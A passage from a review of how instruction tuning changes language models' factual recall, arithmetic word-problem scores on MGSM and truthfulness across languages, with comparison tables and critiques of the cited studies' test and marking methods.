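where Aᵣ is the accuracy of random guessing and A₉ is ChatGPT's accuracy on the English version. Suppose ChatGPT gets 85% on a test with four options and another model gets 55%. The second model's re-scaled accuracy is (55 − 25) / (85 − 25) = 0.50, or 50 points. If its raw accuracy then falls to 49%, the re-scaled figure falls to 40. The formula makes changes look larger than they are, by a factor of about 1.7 in this example.

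The table shows how many points re-scaled accuracy changed after tuning. Each cell gives the change in English, in Chinese, and on average in the eight other languages. All the models have 13 billion parameters.

| Tuned model | Base model | Tuning data | Facts | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | LLaMA | English | −2.0 / −3.0 / +3.1 | +25.5 / +6.7 / +9.2 |
| BayLing | LLaMA | English, Chinese, German | −13.7 / +2.1 / −9.7 | +25.2 / +22.4 / +8.0 |
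| LLaMA2-Chat | LLaMA 2 | Probably mostly English | −10.9 / −15.1 / −6.6 | −4.0 / −19.0 / −10.2 |
| Vicuna v1.5 | LLaMA 2 | User chats in many languages | −7.9 / −11.1 / −2.3 | +12.5 / +8.2 / +10.2 |

Factual scores fell in ten of the twelve comparisons. Alpaca's changes are too small to mean much with fewer than 400 questions per language, and its base model scored only 7.5 points on the Chinese facts, hardly better than chance. The other three models show a clear drop in English and in the average of the eight other languages. Both LLaMA 2 models also lost more in Chinese than in English, even though their base model scored only 40.4 in Chinese, compared with 91.6 in English.

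Gao and colleagues argue that the factual losses can't be explained by chat models generally doing poorly on this kind of test, because they see no such drop on commonsense questions. That is a good argument for BayLing and Vicuna, which improved on commonsense in every column but lost facts in most. It fails for LLaMA2-Chat, which got worse on commonsense everywhere, and by more than it did on facts in Chinese and the eight other languages. Something about the test may have lowered this model's scores. The sample prompt in the paper has no chat markers, and LLaMA2-Chat is the only one of the four models that went through preference tuning, which may have made it more dependent on the chat format. A smaller version of the same model lost far less on HellaSwag in Thellmann and colleagues' tests.

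The team also concludes that multilingual tuning does less damage to factual knowledge than English-only tuning. Vicuna did lose less than LLaMA2-Chat in every column. But BayLing, which was tuned on three languages, lost 9.7 points in the eight other languages, while English-only Alpaca gained 3.1. BayLing also lost far more than Alpaca in English, and did better only in Chinese, one of the languages it was tuned on. A supplementary table lists a gain of 4.2 points for Vicuna in the languages other than English and German, but this must be a mistake, since the paper's other figures imply a loss of about 3.2. The two comparisons point in opposite directions, and the models in each pair differ in much besides tuning language, so they can't support a general rule.

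Tuning had little effect on the deeper levels. Consistency here is the share of questions a model answered correctly in another language that it also answered correctly in English. It was about 95% for LLaMA 2 and within about two points of that for its tuned versions. This is far above the 46% or less in MultiLoKo, partly because MultiLoKo also counts facts a model knows only in English, and partly because the questions here are easier and multiple-choice.

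To test conductivity, Gao and colleagues invented 400 places and assigned them to 20 invented continents. They trained each model on the names in two languages, all the locations in English, and half the locations in the second language, then asked about the other half in the second language. After correction for guessing, the LLaMA 2 base model could retrieve 1.5% of the facts it knew in English when asked in Chinese, and 6% in German. Its tuned versions retrieved none in Chinese. Vicuna reached 13% in German, the best result in the tuning comparison but still low. A model that answers a question correctly in both English and Chinese has therefore probably read the fact in both languages. If so, tuning on English data is unlikely to help the model recall a fact it never learned well in Chinese.

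### Identical prompts on newer models

More recent work has both versions generate a continuation of the same text. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (Khalil and Mourad, 2026) comes from a contest to extract facts from open models without looking anything up. Its prompts were unfinished lists in English. One gave the areas of several lakes and other places, one sentence each, and ended with "The total area of Vygozero is". Answers within 5% of the true figure counted as correct.

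The researchers asked each model 100 questions about areas, sampling 8 to 12 answers per question and taking the most frequent one. The base version of Google's Gemma 3 27B got 88% right and the tuned version 58%. Gemma 3 12B fell from 72% to 32%. The loss was much smaller for Gemma 2 27B, which went from 72% to 64%, and Mistral Nemo, which went from 71% to 66%. The researchers used the same 100 questions to choose the best wording for each model, which inflates all the scores a little.

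This result is the best evidence that instruction tuning can make a model recall fewer facts, not just answer less neatly. The tuned Gemma 3 27B did no better through its normal chat interface, at 59%, so an unfamiliar prompt can't explain the result. Refusals and long sentences probably didn't matter much either, because the question asked for a number and a program extracted it.

Khalil and Mourad go further and say that the tuned model forgot facts. Their evidence is that the share of questions with the right answer in at least one sample fell from 95% to 69% in Gemma 3 27B, but only from 90% to 87% in Mistral Nemo. (Their text and table disagree on whether the tuned figures come from the completion prompt or the chat interface.) The drop is suggestive, but a dozen samples is not many. Tuning may well make a model repeat its most likely answer more often, so a fact could drop out of the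 samples while remaining the model's second most likely answer.

The loss also depends heavily on the kind of fact. When the pair ran their full system on the contest's 475 test questions, changing only the weights and re-fitting the system's thresholds, both Gemma 3 models lost 8.5 points, Mistral Nemo lost 1.6 and Gemma 2 lost nothing. The test set included questions about stock exchanges, prizes, places of death and national borders. In a separate comparison, with one system built around the base model and another around the tuned model, the gap was 20 points for areas and barely 1 for borders. Tuning seems to hurt recall most for exact figures that appear in few documents, and hardly at all for widely repeated facts.

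The Khalil and Mourad comparison used only English prompts, but it matters for other languages. Questions like those in MultiLoKo, about a regional radio station or a politician known in one country, also concern facts that appear in few documents. If tuned models lose rare facts first, a test of local knowledge should show a larger loss than a translated exam, and it does. However, no one has yet run the comparison with prompts in several languages, so the link is only plausible.

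An average can also hide losses. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, followed individual questions through training and counted those that a model answered correctly before and wrongly after. Some of these flips are luck. On a test with k options, they estimate the share due to guessing as

(1 − a) / (k − 1) × (1 − b),

where a is the accuracy before training and b the accuracy after. Two versions that both score 60% on a four-option test would thus turn about 5% of the questions from right to wrong by chance alone. Beyond that, instruction tuning of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models caused low to moderate losses overall, with peaks in questions on culture and general knowledge, and clear gains in mathematics. Larger models lost less. The benchmarks were not a multilingual suite, but the finding is a reason for caution about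 the flat exam scores that most tuned models get in other languages. A model whose MMLU score stays at 55% may have lost some facts and gained about as many correct answers elsewhere.

### Are the facts still stored?

Harmon and colleagues warn that a model that can no longer answer a question after tuning may still know the fact and only have become harder to prompt. Researchers can examine this more directly by looking at the network's internal states.

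Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, did so for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They gave a model a true statement, such as "Paris is in France", and recorded its internal state at every layer and token. Then they gave it a false version, "Seattle is in France", and replaced one internal state at a time with its counterpart from the true version. If a swap pushes the model's verdict from "false" towards "true", the state at that layer and token must carry some of the relevant knowledge. Repeating this over hundreds of statements maps where the model handles a given kind of fact.

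The maps of the base and tuned Llama models were almost identical, with correlations of 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements, including two small sets about translations between Spanish and English. Du and colleagues then swapped states between the two models. States from the base model nearly always worked in the tuned model, but states from the tuned model often failed in the base model. They infer that tuning keeps the base model's way of representing facts and adds new ways.

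That is evidence against wholesale erasure, but the test statements were simple ones about cities, numbers and common words, which both versions could judge correctly. The method shows where a model handles facts it still knows, so it can't measure how many facts were lost. A model is more likely to lose an obscure fact, such as the exact area of a lake in northern Russia, than the country Paris is in.

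*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained a model on new facts one after another until it could no longer answer questions about earlier ones. Initial training on each fact raised the probability the model assigned to a sentence stating it. When the training used repeated statements, facts that the model could no longer give in answer to any question still kept about 69% of that increase. When asked about an old fact, the model usually gave the newest one. Something similar could happen after instruction tuning, with a fact still in the weights but another answer more likely. However, this experiment trained the model on single facts, not general instructions.

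If facts survive in this form, the right kind of tuning should make them easier to recall, and there is some evidence for this in languages other than English. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) trained two 7-billion-parameter base models, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5, on multiple-choice questions about facts in 12 languages. They then tested the models with open-ended questions about a separate set of facts, excluding any that overlapped with the training questions.

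Supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers raised Qwen's score on this written test from 47.7% to 50.5% in languages it had trained on, but did little for OLMo, a mainly English model. Reinforcement learning worked better. The model answered each question in all 12 languages and earned a point for each correct answer, lost half a point for any answer not among the options, and got a bonus if all 12 were right. Qwen's score rose by 9.4 points in the trained languages and by 8.2 in ten languages outside the training, while OLMo's rose by 8.4 and 5.9. The test used different facts from the training, so the models can't have learned the answers there. Some of the gain may come from habits the reward encouraged, such as answering briefly and in the right language.

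This was training for factual questions rather than general instruction tuning, and it slightly reduced performance on harder material. Qwen's score on a multilingual version of MMLU fell by 0.6 points in well-resourced languages and by 2.1 points in Indonesian, Bengali and Swahili.

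## Do tuned models solve arithmetic word problems better in other languages?

More often than not, an instruction-tuned model solves more arithmetic word problems than its base model, both in English and in other widely used languages. The gains are largest when the tuning data includes a lot of mathematics. One model lost about a third of its score after being tuned on general instructions. The standard multilingual test contains translation errors, and the programs that mark it often misread correct answers, so the evidence is weaker than it looks.

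### From GSM8K to MGSM

GSM8K has about 7,500 English school arithmetic problems for training and 1,319 for testing. Each takes two to eight steps to solve. MGSM consists of the first 250 test problems translated into Bengali, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Telugu and Thai.

Models solve arithmetic word problems better when they write out the intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. *mCoT* (Lai and Nissim, 2024) shows one model's answers in all eleven languages to a problem in which Terry eats two yogurts a day, four yogurts cost $5, and the model must find how much Terry spends in 30 days. In English, the model wrote that Terry eats 2 × 30 = 60 yogurts, that each costs 5 / 4 = $1.25, and that the total is 60 × 1.25 = $75. In French, it instead calculated that Terry needs 60 / 4 = 15 packs at $5 each. In Telugu, it treated $5 as the price of one yogurt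 and answered $300.

Every answer is a whole number, so in principle a program can mark answers in any language the same way. But the test is small enough that each question is worth 0.4 points, and a score near 40% has a standard error of about 3 points. A difference of a few points in one language could easily be due to chance.

### Matched pairs on MGSM

*Massively Multilingual Adaptation of Large Language Models Using Bilingual Translation Data* (2025) gives the most detailed scores for base models and their tuned versions. It is a study of further pretraining that tested many existing models for comparison. The prompts for both versions included three solved examples, and a program searched the output for the answer using lenient matching. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the base model, then the tuned model, when the examples gave answers without working.

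| Language | Llama 2 7B / Chat | TowerBase 7B / TowerInstruct | Occiglot 7B / Instruct | LLaMAX Llama 3 8B / Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 17.6 → 22.8 | 11.6 → 15.2 | 30.0 → 46.4 | 24.4 → 25.2 |
| Spanish | 11.2 → 19.6 | 9.2 → 15.6 | 27.2 → 40.0 | 26.0 → 17.2 |
| French | 12.0 → 19.2 | 8.8 → 12.8 | 21.6 → 31.6 | 22.0 → 17.2 |
| German | 8.0 → 16.8 | 8.4 → 10.0 | 21.2 → 34.0 | 20.4 → 17.6 |
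| Russian | 8.0 → 14.4 | 10.0 → 10.0 | 15.2 → 23.6 | 22.8 → 15.6 |
| Chinese | 6.8 → 10.0 | 8.8 → 7.2 | 9.6 → 31.2 | 24.4 → 10.4 |
| Japanese | 2.4 → 2.4 | 4.8 → 1.6 | 6.4 → 18.4 | 20.8 → 11.2 |
| Thai | 0.8 → 2.8 | 1.6 → 2.0 | 8.0 → 11.2 | 26.8 → 12.8 |
| Bengali | 2.8 → 2.8 | 2.4 → 1.6 | 3.2 → 4.8 | 13.2 → 12.0 |
| Swahili | 2.8 → 0.8 | 1.2 → 1.6 | 2.4 → 6.4 | 21.2 → 10.8 |
| Telugu | 1.2 → 0.8 | 0.8 → 2.0 | 1.6 → 2.8 | 6.8 → 6.0 |
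| Average | 6.7 → 10.2 | 6.2 → 7.2 | 13.3 → 22.8 | 20.8 → 14.2 |

When the three examples included step-by-step working, the average for each of the four pairs moved in the same direction as before. Occiglot rose from 14.1% to 22.2%, for instance, and LLaMAX fell from 20.0% to 17.2%. The study also includes BLOOM and BLOOMZ, but both scored below 3%, too low to show an effect.

The three pairs that improved gained mostly in languages where the base model could already solve some problems. Occiglot gained 13 points in German and Spanish and about one in Telugu. One would expect this if tuning helps a model apply arithmetic it has already learned to questions it can already read.

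Occiglot's gain of almost 22 points in Chinese needs a different explanation, which may be that tuning did little more than make its Chinese answers readable to the marking program. In the same study, the base version of Llama 3 8B scored 47.2% in Spanish but only 2.8% in Chinese, a gap so wide that the program probably missed many correct Chinese answers. Mistral 7B, the model Occiglot was built from, scored 33.6% in Chinese in Lai and Nissim's tests. Even the direction of change depends on the test, since the tuned model in one Occiglot pair scored about three points lower than its base on the translated GSM8K that Thellmann and colleagues used.

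All of these models are old and weak at arithmetic. Scores for a somewhat newer pair, the base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B, come from two separate studies. The base model, tested with three worked examples, averaged 68.9% over Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Russian and Spanish. The tuned model averaged 68.7% over the same languages in *Learn Globally, Speak Locally* (2025), where the prompts called for reasoning in the language of the question. In Telugu, the tuned model scored 29.6% and the base model about 9%, but in Swahili the tuned model scored slightly lower, 14.0% against 17.2%. These comparisons are rough because the prompts and marking differed, but they give no sign that tuning helped in the well-resourced languages.

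### General instructions and mathematical training

With most matched pairs, we can't separate the effect of learning to follow instructions from that of extra training in mathematics. LLaMAX is informative because its developers tuned it on Alpaca, a set of general instructions. The Llama 3 version got worse in every language but English, and its scores in Thai, Chinese and Swahili fell by about half. An earlier version based on Llama 2 improved from 3.4% to 5.1%, but its starting score was too low to fall much.

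mCoT is at the other extreme. To make it, Lai and Nissim tuned the base version of Mistral 7B on nothing but mathematical problems with worked solutions. They combined two English collections, totalling about 580,000 examples, and had Google Translate put them into MGSM's ten other languages, for 6.3 million examples in all. The table compares the resulting model with its base. The base model saw eight worked examples in the language of the question (two in Telugu), so it had plenty of guidance on format.

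| Language | Mistral 7B, base (%) | mCoT 7B (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 7.2 | 67.2 | 60.0 |
| Telugu | 2.8 | 62.4 | 59.6 |
| Bengali | 12.0 | 65.6 | 53.6 |
| Thai | 14.8 | 67.6 | 52.8 |
| Japanese | 20.0 | 65.2 | 45.2 |
| Russian | 30.8 | 66.8 | 36.0 |
| German | 27.6 | 61.2 | 33.6 |
| Spanish | 35.6 | 68.4 | 32.8 |
| French | 32.4 | 63.8 | 31.4 |
| Chinese | 33.6 | 64.8 | 31.2 |
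| English | 45.6 | 71.6 | 26.0 |

The model improved in every language tested, and most in those where it had scored lowest. A 7-billion-parameter model can evidently improve on a weak score in Swahili. By contrast, in older models, mathematical training in English carried over to Spanish but not to Bengali. WizardMath 7B, a Llama 2 model tuned on English mathematics, scored 34.8% in Spanish, compared with 11.2% for plain Llama 2, but both scored 2.0% in Bengali.

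Lai and Nissim also measured how often the model solved the same problem in both of two languages. After tuning, it did so more than 50% of the time for most language pairs. A model that solves 65% of problems in each language would solve about 42% in both (0.65 × 0.65) if its successes were unrelated. Some overlap beyond that is inevitable because some problems are easier than others, but the result is consistent with the model using similar reasoning in different languages.

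Part of the improvement comes from training on problems similar to those in the test. One of the two English collections consists of rewritten problems from the training sets of GSM8K and a harder mathematics test, so MGSM closely resembles mCoT's training data. mCoT outscored OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in nearly every language on MGSM, but on MSVAMP, a set of 1,000 translated problems from another source, it averaged 57.7% compared with 66.0% for GPT-3.5.

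mCoT is history as a model, since newer ones score far higher. It remains the cleanest demonstration here of what mathematical data can do, though it says little about ordinary instruction tuning, in which mathematics is only one ingredient.

### When base models come out ahead

The largest reported losses come from a study of English problems. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) tested eight matched pairs of base and tuned models on GSM8K, from Qwen3 0.6B to Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. Every model had 20 attempts at each problem, and the problem counted as solved if any attempt was right (Pass@20). Each cell gives the base model's score, then the tuned model's, in percent.

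| Model | Zero-shot, with reasoning steps | With eight worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 86.5 → 84.8 | 83.3 → 85.8 |
| SmolLM 3B | 86.5 → 72.0 | 93.3 → 90.1 |
| Llama 3 3B | 56.7 → 61.9 | 73.9 → 81.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.7 → 67.9 | 93.0 → 96.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 97.7 → 67.0 | 96.2 → 97.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.8 → 58.2 | 95.4 → 91.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 96.6 → 69.9 | 97.1 → 95.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 98.9 → 67.6 | 97.9 → 95.8 |

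Without examples in the prompt, the tuned model did worse than its base model in seven of the eight pairs, and for the five largest models it scored 27 to 33 points lower. With eight examples, the tuned model did better in four pairs and worse in four, and no gap exceeded 7.4 points. Munjal and colleagues infer that tuned models depend more on familiar prompting patterns than on their own reasoning.

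That conclusion goes too far, because the two versions did not take the same test. To get 20 answers from a base model, the team started one from each of its 20 most probable first tokens. The tuned models sampled freely, but at a temperature of 0.05, a setting at which a model nearly always picks its most probable token. Their 20 attempts must have been almost identical. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, it succeeds at least once in 20 with probability

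1 − (1 − p)²⁰.

If a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each try, 20 independent tries give it about a 99% chance of at least one correct answer, while a model that gives the same answer every time stays at 20%. Pass@20 therefore favors models whose answers vary, and only the base models' answers did.

The sampling can't explain the whole result, because it was no fairer when the prompt contained examples, and the tuned models did well there. Formatting is a likelier cause of the zero-shot drop. The tuned models had to put their reasoning and answer into JSON, a strict data format, whereas a small language model extracted the base models' answers from free text. The tuned Kimi K2 scored 67.6% zero-shot, while the tuned Qwen3 0.6B, with less than a thousandth as many parameters, scored 84.8%. It is hard to believe that Kimi K2 is the worse of the two at school arithmetic. *MGSM-Pro*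 (Xu, Uemura and colleagues, 2026) also tested tuned models zero-shot but let them write normally. DeepSeek V3, the predecessor of V3.1, solved 98.7% of 225 problems from the same test set.

Munjal and colleagues also tested models on Math-500, a set of more advanced problems. Tuning raised Llama 3 3B from 29.0% to 67.2%, but the outcome for larger models depended on the program used to mark the answers. The base version of Qwen3 14B scored 10.8 points higher than the tuned version under one program and 0.8 points higher under another. The tuned models did much worse on Math-Perturb Hard, which alters such problems so that the usual method no longer works. Kimi K2 fell from 94.2% to 76.3%, and Llama 3 70B from 59.8% to 22.2%. The team reports no results for base models on the altered problems, so these drops can't be attributed to tuning.

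On MedCalc, a test of clinical calculations, the base version scored higher in six of the eight zero-shot comparisons. The sampling was unequal here too. The base versions of SmolLM and Llama 3 3B also have identical scores in six of the seven categories, which looks like a copying mistake.

*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found the opposite effect of examples on tuned models. According to its full title, zero-shot prompting can be stronger than few-shot. The study also covered GSM8K, but left out base models because they often repeated themselves or ignored the instruction.

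Nobody has repeated the Munjal comparison in other languages, but its sensitivity to the prompt probably carries over. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs* (2025) tested models on MGSM in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu with two examples in the prompt because using one or none gave inconsistent results. The size of the zero-shot drop is not reliable evidence about tuned models in Swahili, and it may be weak evidence even about tuned models in English.

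### Errors in MGSM and its marking

MGSM has problems of its own. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Google researchers Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) set out to explain why strong models that scored near 98% in English did surprisingly badly in French, a language with abundant training text. GPT-5, for example, scored 97.6% in English and 95.2% in Swahili, but 80.0% in French.

Some of the questions were mistranslated. In one English problem, every second glass is cheaper, while in the German version every additional glass is. Another German question asks how many girls are in the scouts instead of how many are not. One translation changed "5 less" to "5 times less", and another changed Tuesday to Thursday, though most models still solved that problem as intended. The English originals have faults too, and the team reworded 22 of the 250, including one whose official answer didn't follow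 from the question.

The second cause was the marking program, which came from Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. It searched the output for a fixed word, such as "Answer" in the relevant language, and took the last number after it. It treated a full stop as a decimal point, so it read the French "2.000", meaning two thousand, as 2. The program also failed on Bengali numerals, which Gemma models often used.

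Peter and colleagues corrected the questions and wrote a more flexible program. The table shows three tuned models' percentage scores before and after both changes.

| Language | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | GPT OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97.6 → 99.6 | 98.4 → 100.0 | 97.6 → 99.6 |
| French | 80.0 → 98.4 | 86.8 → 98.0 | 84.4 → 97.6 |
| German | 93.6 → 99.6 | 92.0 → 97.2 | 92.0 → 98.8 |
| Spanish | 92.0 → 98.8 | 92.4 → 97.2 | 91.6 → 98.4 |
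| Russian | 95.2 → 99.6 | 92.4 → 96.8 | 95.6 → 98.8 |
| Chinese | 94.0 → 100.0 | 87.6 → 95.2 | 91.2 → 99.2 |
| Japanese | 91.2 → 100.0 | 85.6 → 93.2 | 86.8 → 95.2 |
| Thai | 94.0 → 98.8 | 90.4 → 95.2 | 92.0 → 95.6 |
| Bengali | 94.4 → 99.2 | 45.2 → 91.2 | 82.4 → 94.8 |
| Telugu | 92.4 → 99.6 | 85.6 → 93.6 | 88.4 → 98.0 |
| Swahili | 95.2 → 98.4 | 86.4 → 91.6 | 75.6 → 81.2 |

The new marking program alone raised GPT-5's score in French by 10 points, and correcting the questions raised it by another 8.4. The program raised Gemma's score in Bengali by 41 points without any change to the questions.

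Peter and colleagues conclude that the gap between languages effectively disappears for the strongest models. The marking results are convincing, but the corrected questions make the models look somewhat better than they are. The team retranslated a question when most of the strong models failed it, checked whether models could now solve it, and tried again or reworded it if they could not. A question that was translated correctly but was harder to understand in Telugu could therefore have been rewritten until it was easy. Smaller models still show a gap on the corrected test. GPT OSS 20B, for example, scores 18 points lower in Swahili than in English.

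The study included no base models, so its findings apply to matched pairs of base and tuned models only by inference. Faulty questions limit the highest score a model can reach. In German, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all scored about 94% before correction, which suggests that roughly one question in sixteen could not be answered correctly as marked. This limit matters little for a pair scoring 20% and 30%. Marking errors are a bigger problem, because tuning can change how a model writes numbers. An error in reading Bengali numerals could easily be mistaken for a large loss or gain from tuning.

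PolyMath, another mathematics test, has similar faults to MGSM. *Discovered Problems in PolyMath Dataset*, posted by dardem on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reported three wrong reference answers in the test's English part, and the errors had spread to its other languages.

Even in a clean version of MGSM, models may have seen the questions in training, because they have been public since 2022. Xu and colleagues rewrote 225 of them with new numbers, in English, French, Chinese, Japanese and five African languages. Gemma 3 27B's average score fell from 72.4% to 59.0%, and to 54.2% when the team also added an irrelevant sentence. Changing only the names usually did not lower scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost about 17 points in English from the new numbers alone, whereas DeepSeek V3 lost 5 in English and 10 in Yoruba. Scores may have fallen because the models had memorised the original questions,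 though some of the new sums may also be harder.

A tuned model could score higher than its base model because it was trained on problems like those in GSM8K, as both mCoT and EuroLLM were. Testing both versions on problems with the numbers changed would be a useful check. Xu and colleagues tested 12 models, but did not include both the base and tuned versions of any of them.

### Reasoning in English or in the language of the question

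A correct number also doesn't show which language the model reasoned in. The researchers who created MGSM found that two large models of the time, GPT-3 and PaLM, did better when the worked examples reasoned in English. Xu and colleagues cite later work with the same finding, and their prompt asks for reasoning in "clear English" whatever the language of the question.

*Learn Globally, Speak Locally* measured the effect of tuning that pushes a model towards reasoning in English. The researchers further trained the already tuned Qwen2.5 7B on 1,000 difficult mathematics questions with long English solutions. They then tested it in MGSM's ten non-English languages, with prompts meant to keep the reasoning in the language of the question. A program identified the language of each output, and the last column counts only answers that were correct and in the question's language.

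| Further training | Correct (%) | Right language (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7 | 99.0 | 58.1 |
| English solutions | 66.7 | 31.0 | 21.9 |
| The same solutions, machine-translated | 45.2 | 99.7 | 45.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with a language reward (M2A) | 59.0 | 97.8 | 58.1 |

Training in English raised accuracy by 8 points, but most of the model's reasoning was no longer in the user's language. In French, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 79.6%, while the share of answers in French fell from 100% to 5.8%. In Swahili, accuracy rose from 14.0% to 18.6%, and none of the answers were in Swahili.

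Training on translated solutions kept the model in the right language but lowered its accuracy by 13.5 points. The model may reason worse outside English, but the quality of the data may matter as much, because Google Translate produced the training solutions and long mathematical arguments are easy to garble. mCoT improved greatly with machine-translated solutions, although it started from a much weaker model and its solutions were for simpler problems.

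The fourth method, M2A, rewards the model for staying in the language of the question and for following the meaning of the English solution. The tuned model's average score is almost the same as the original model's, but scores in some languages changed greatly. Russian rose from 65.6% to 80.5% and French from 62.4% to 75.7%, while Telugu fell from 29.6% to 14.9% and Swahili from 14.0% to 3.7%.

Reasoning models trained on far more data do the same. In *MMATH*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues tested such models on 374 harder problems in ten languages. Even DeepSeek R1 performed very differently across languages and often replied in a language the user had not asked for.

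Reasoning in English helps someone who needs only the number, but not a pupil in Nairobi who wants to follow the working in Swahili. The measured effect on a matched pair also depends on how answers are scored. A program that takes the last number in the output will credit an English solution to a French problem, but the Kaggle program first looks for the French word for "answer" and could give the same solution no credit.

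## Are tuned models more truthful in other languages, and is their confidence better founded?

Instruction tuning usually makes a model less likely to repeat popular misconceptions, but the improvement tends to be smaller outside English. In Basque, Google's Gemma 2 models improve almost as much as in English, while Meta's Llama 3 models improve only a little. Tuned models also tend to be overconfident. In the one large multilingual experiment on this, supervised fine-tuning usually widened the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

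### Questions that invite a false answer

One question in TruthfulQA is why chameleons change colour. Many people think they do it to blend into the background, which counts as a false answer. True answers include regulating their temperature and defending their territory against other chameleons. The other 816 questions, on subjects such as health, law and finance, each have a similar list of true answers and a list of tempting false ones.

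Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) designed *TruthfulQA* to catch errors that a model learns by imitating people. The chameleon myth is common on the web, for example, so a model trained to produce likely text is likely to repeat it. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful, though all of those models are long obsolete. Lin and colleagues suggested that training models on something other than imitating web text would help more than making them larger, and instruction tuning is a test of that suggestion.

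Most versions of the test in other languages are machine translations. This includes the EU21 version, on which the tuned model scored higher than its base model in ten of twelve matched pairs. *Selected Languages are All You Need for Cross-lingual Truthfulness Transfer* (2024) used GPT-4 to translate the test into eight languages, including Thai and Arabic. Three native speakers voted on each translation and accepted 96.4%, and the team corrected the errors it found.

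For *Truth Knows No Language* (2025), Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues had professionals translate all 817 questions into Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque. The first three are closely related, while Basque has no known relatives and the least available text of the four. The team tested six base models and their tuned versions, two from the Gemma 2 family and four from Llama 3 and 3.1, with between 8 and 70 billion parameters. Each prompt included six solved examples, which the tuned models received as earlier turns of a conversation. Both versions of each model therefore had the same help in a format that suited them, which is not true of most comparisons of factual recall.

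### Multiple choice and a model as judge

The team scored the models in three ways. One was a multiple-choice score called MC2, which is the total probability a model gives to the true answers divided by the total it gives to all the listed answers. If a model gives two true answers probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, and two false ones 0.04 and 0.03, its score on that question is 0.03 / 0.10, or 30%.

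For the second method, the models wrote their own answers and another language model judged whether they were true. The third method used human markers on a smaller set of answers, which also let the team check the judge. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of answers on which two markers agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Two markers who agree on 85% of answers, when chance alone would give 50%, have a kappa of 0.70. An older judge built on Llama 2 reached 0.71 in English but only 0.20 in Basque, so its Basque marks were almost worthless. The team instead trained a tuned Gemma 2 9B on the original English marking data and machine translations of it. That judge reached between 0.70 and 0.75 in four of the languages and 0.60 in Basque. It agreed with people far better than MC2 did.

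The table shows the share of answers that this judge marked as truthful, in percent, for the base model and then the tuned one.

| Model | English | Spanish | Catalan | Galician | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 55.7 → 84.0 | 48.3 → 82.4 | 48.8 → 78.0 | 47.7 → 77.8 | 41.2 → 73.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 46.0 → 82.9 | 46.5 → 80.2 | 48.1 → 78.2 | 52.9 → 76.7 | 40.4 → 68.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 44.2 → 75.9 | 59.1 → 71.7 | 58.8 → 69.2 | 64.1 → 68.7 | 48.2 → 51.7 |
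| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.0 → 79.1 | 62.5 → 66.2 | 60.5 → 62.7 | 60.5 → 66.0 | 47.0 → 49.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.3 → 66.2 | 49.0 → 66.3 | 44.6 → 65.5 | 47.7 → 57.9 | 37.1 → 47.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.9 → 71.0 | 44.4 → 66.2 | 39.4 → 61.2 | 51.5 → 55.6 | 38.6 → 40.6 |
| Average gain (points) | 30.2 | 20.5 | 19.1 | 13.0 | 13.0 |

Every tuned model scores higher than its base model in every language. No other test in this comparison gives such a consistent result. But the averages hide a large difference between the two families. The average gain in Basque is 13 points, with the Gemma models gaining about 30 and the Llama models fewer than 5 on average. In English, the Llama models gain 29 points.

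The difference between the Gemma and Llama families looks real, although the judge was a Gemma model and might have scored other Gemma models too highly. To check, Calvo Figueras and colleagues trained a second judge from the Llama 3.1 family, and the scores hardly changed. Under that judge, Gemma 2 27B still rises from 45% to 74% in Basque, while Llama 3 70B stays at 51%. Human markers also rated the tuned Gemma well above the two tuned Llama models they assessed in Basque.

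Tuning raises multiple-choice scores by 12.5 points in English, 10.5 in Spanish, 12.0 in Catalan, 9.4 in Galician and only 1.8 in Basque. The Basque gain again comes entirely from the Gemma models, which each improve by about 5.5 points. The four Llama pairs each change by less than a point, two up and two down.

The base models' multiple-choice scores are highest in Basque, averaging 49.9% compared with 45.2% in English. This probably doesn't reflect greater knowledge. A model trained on hundreds of English repetitions of a myth will favour the false answers, while a model with little Basque ability may spread its probability more evenly and score closer to the middle. If so, tuning has less to correct in Basque, and a small multiple-choice gain there is hard to interpret.

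### "I have no comment"

The judge's scores for base models are also strange, because most of these models score as less truthful in English than in Spanish, Catalan or Galician, the opposite of what the amount of training text in each language would suggest.

The explanation lies in one of the six solved examples, where the question is what the square root of banana is and the answer given is "I have no comment." The example is meant to show that a model may decline to answer, and TruthfulQA counts such a reply as truthful because it asserts nothing false. If a base model copies this reply often enough, its truthfulness score rises without any gain in knowledge.

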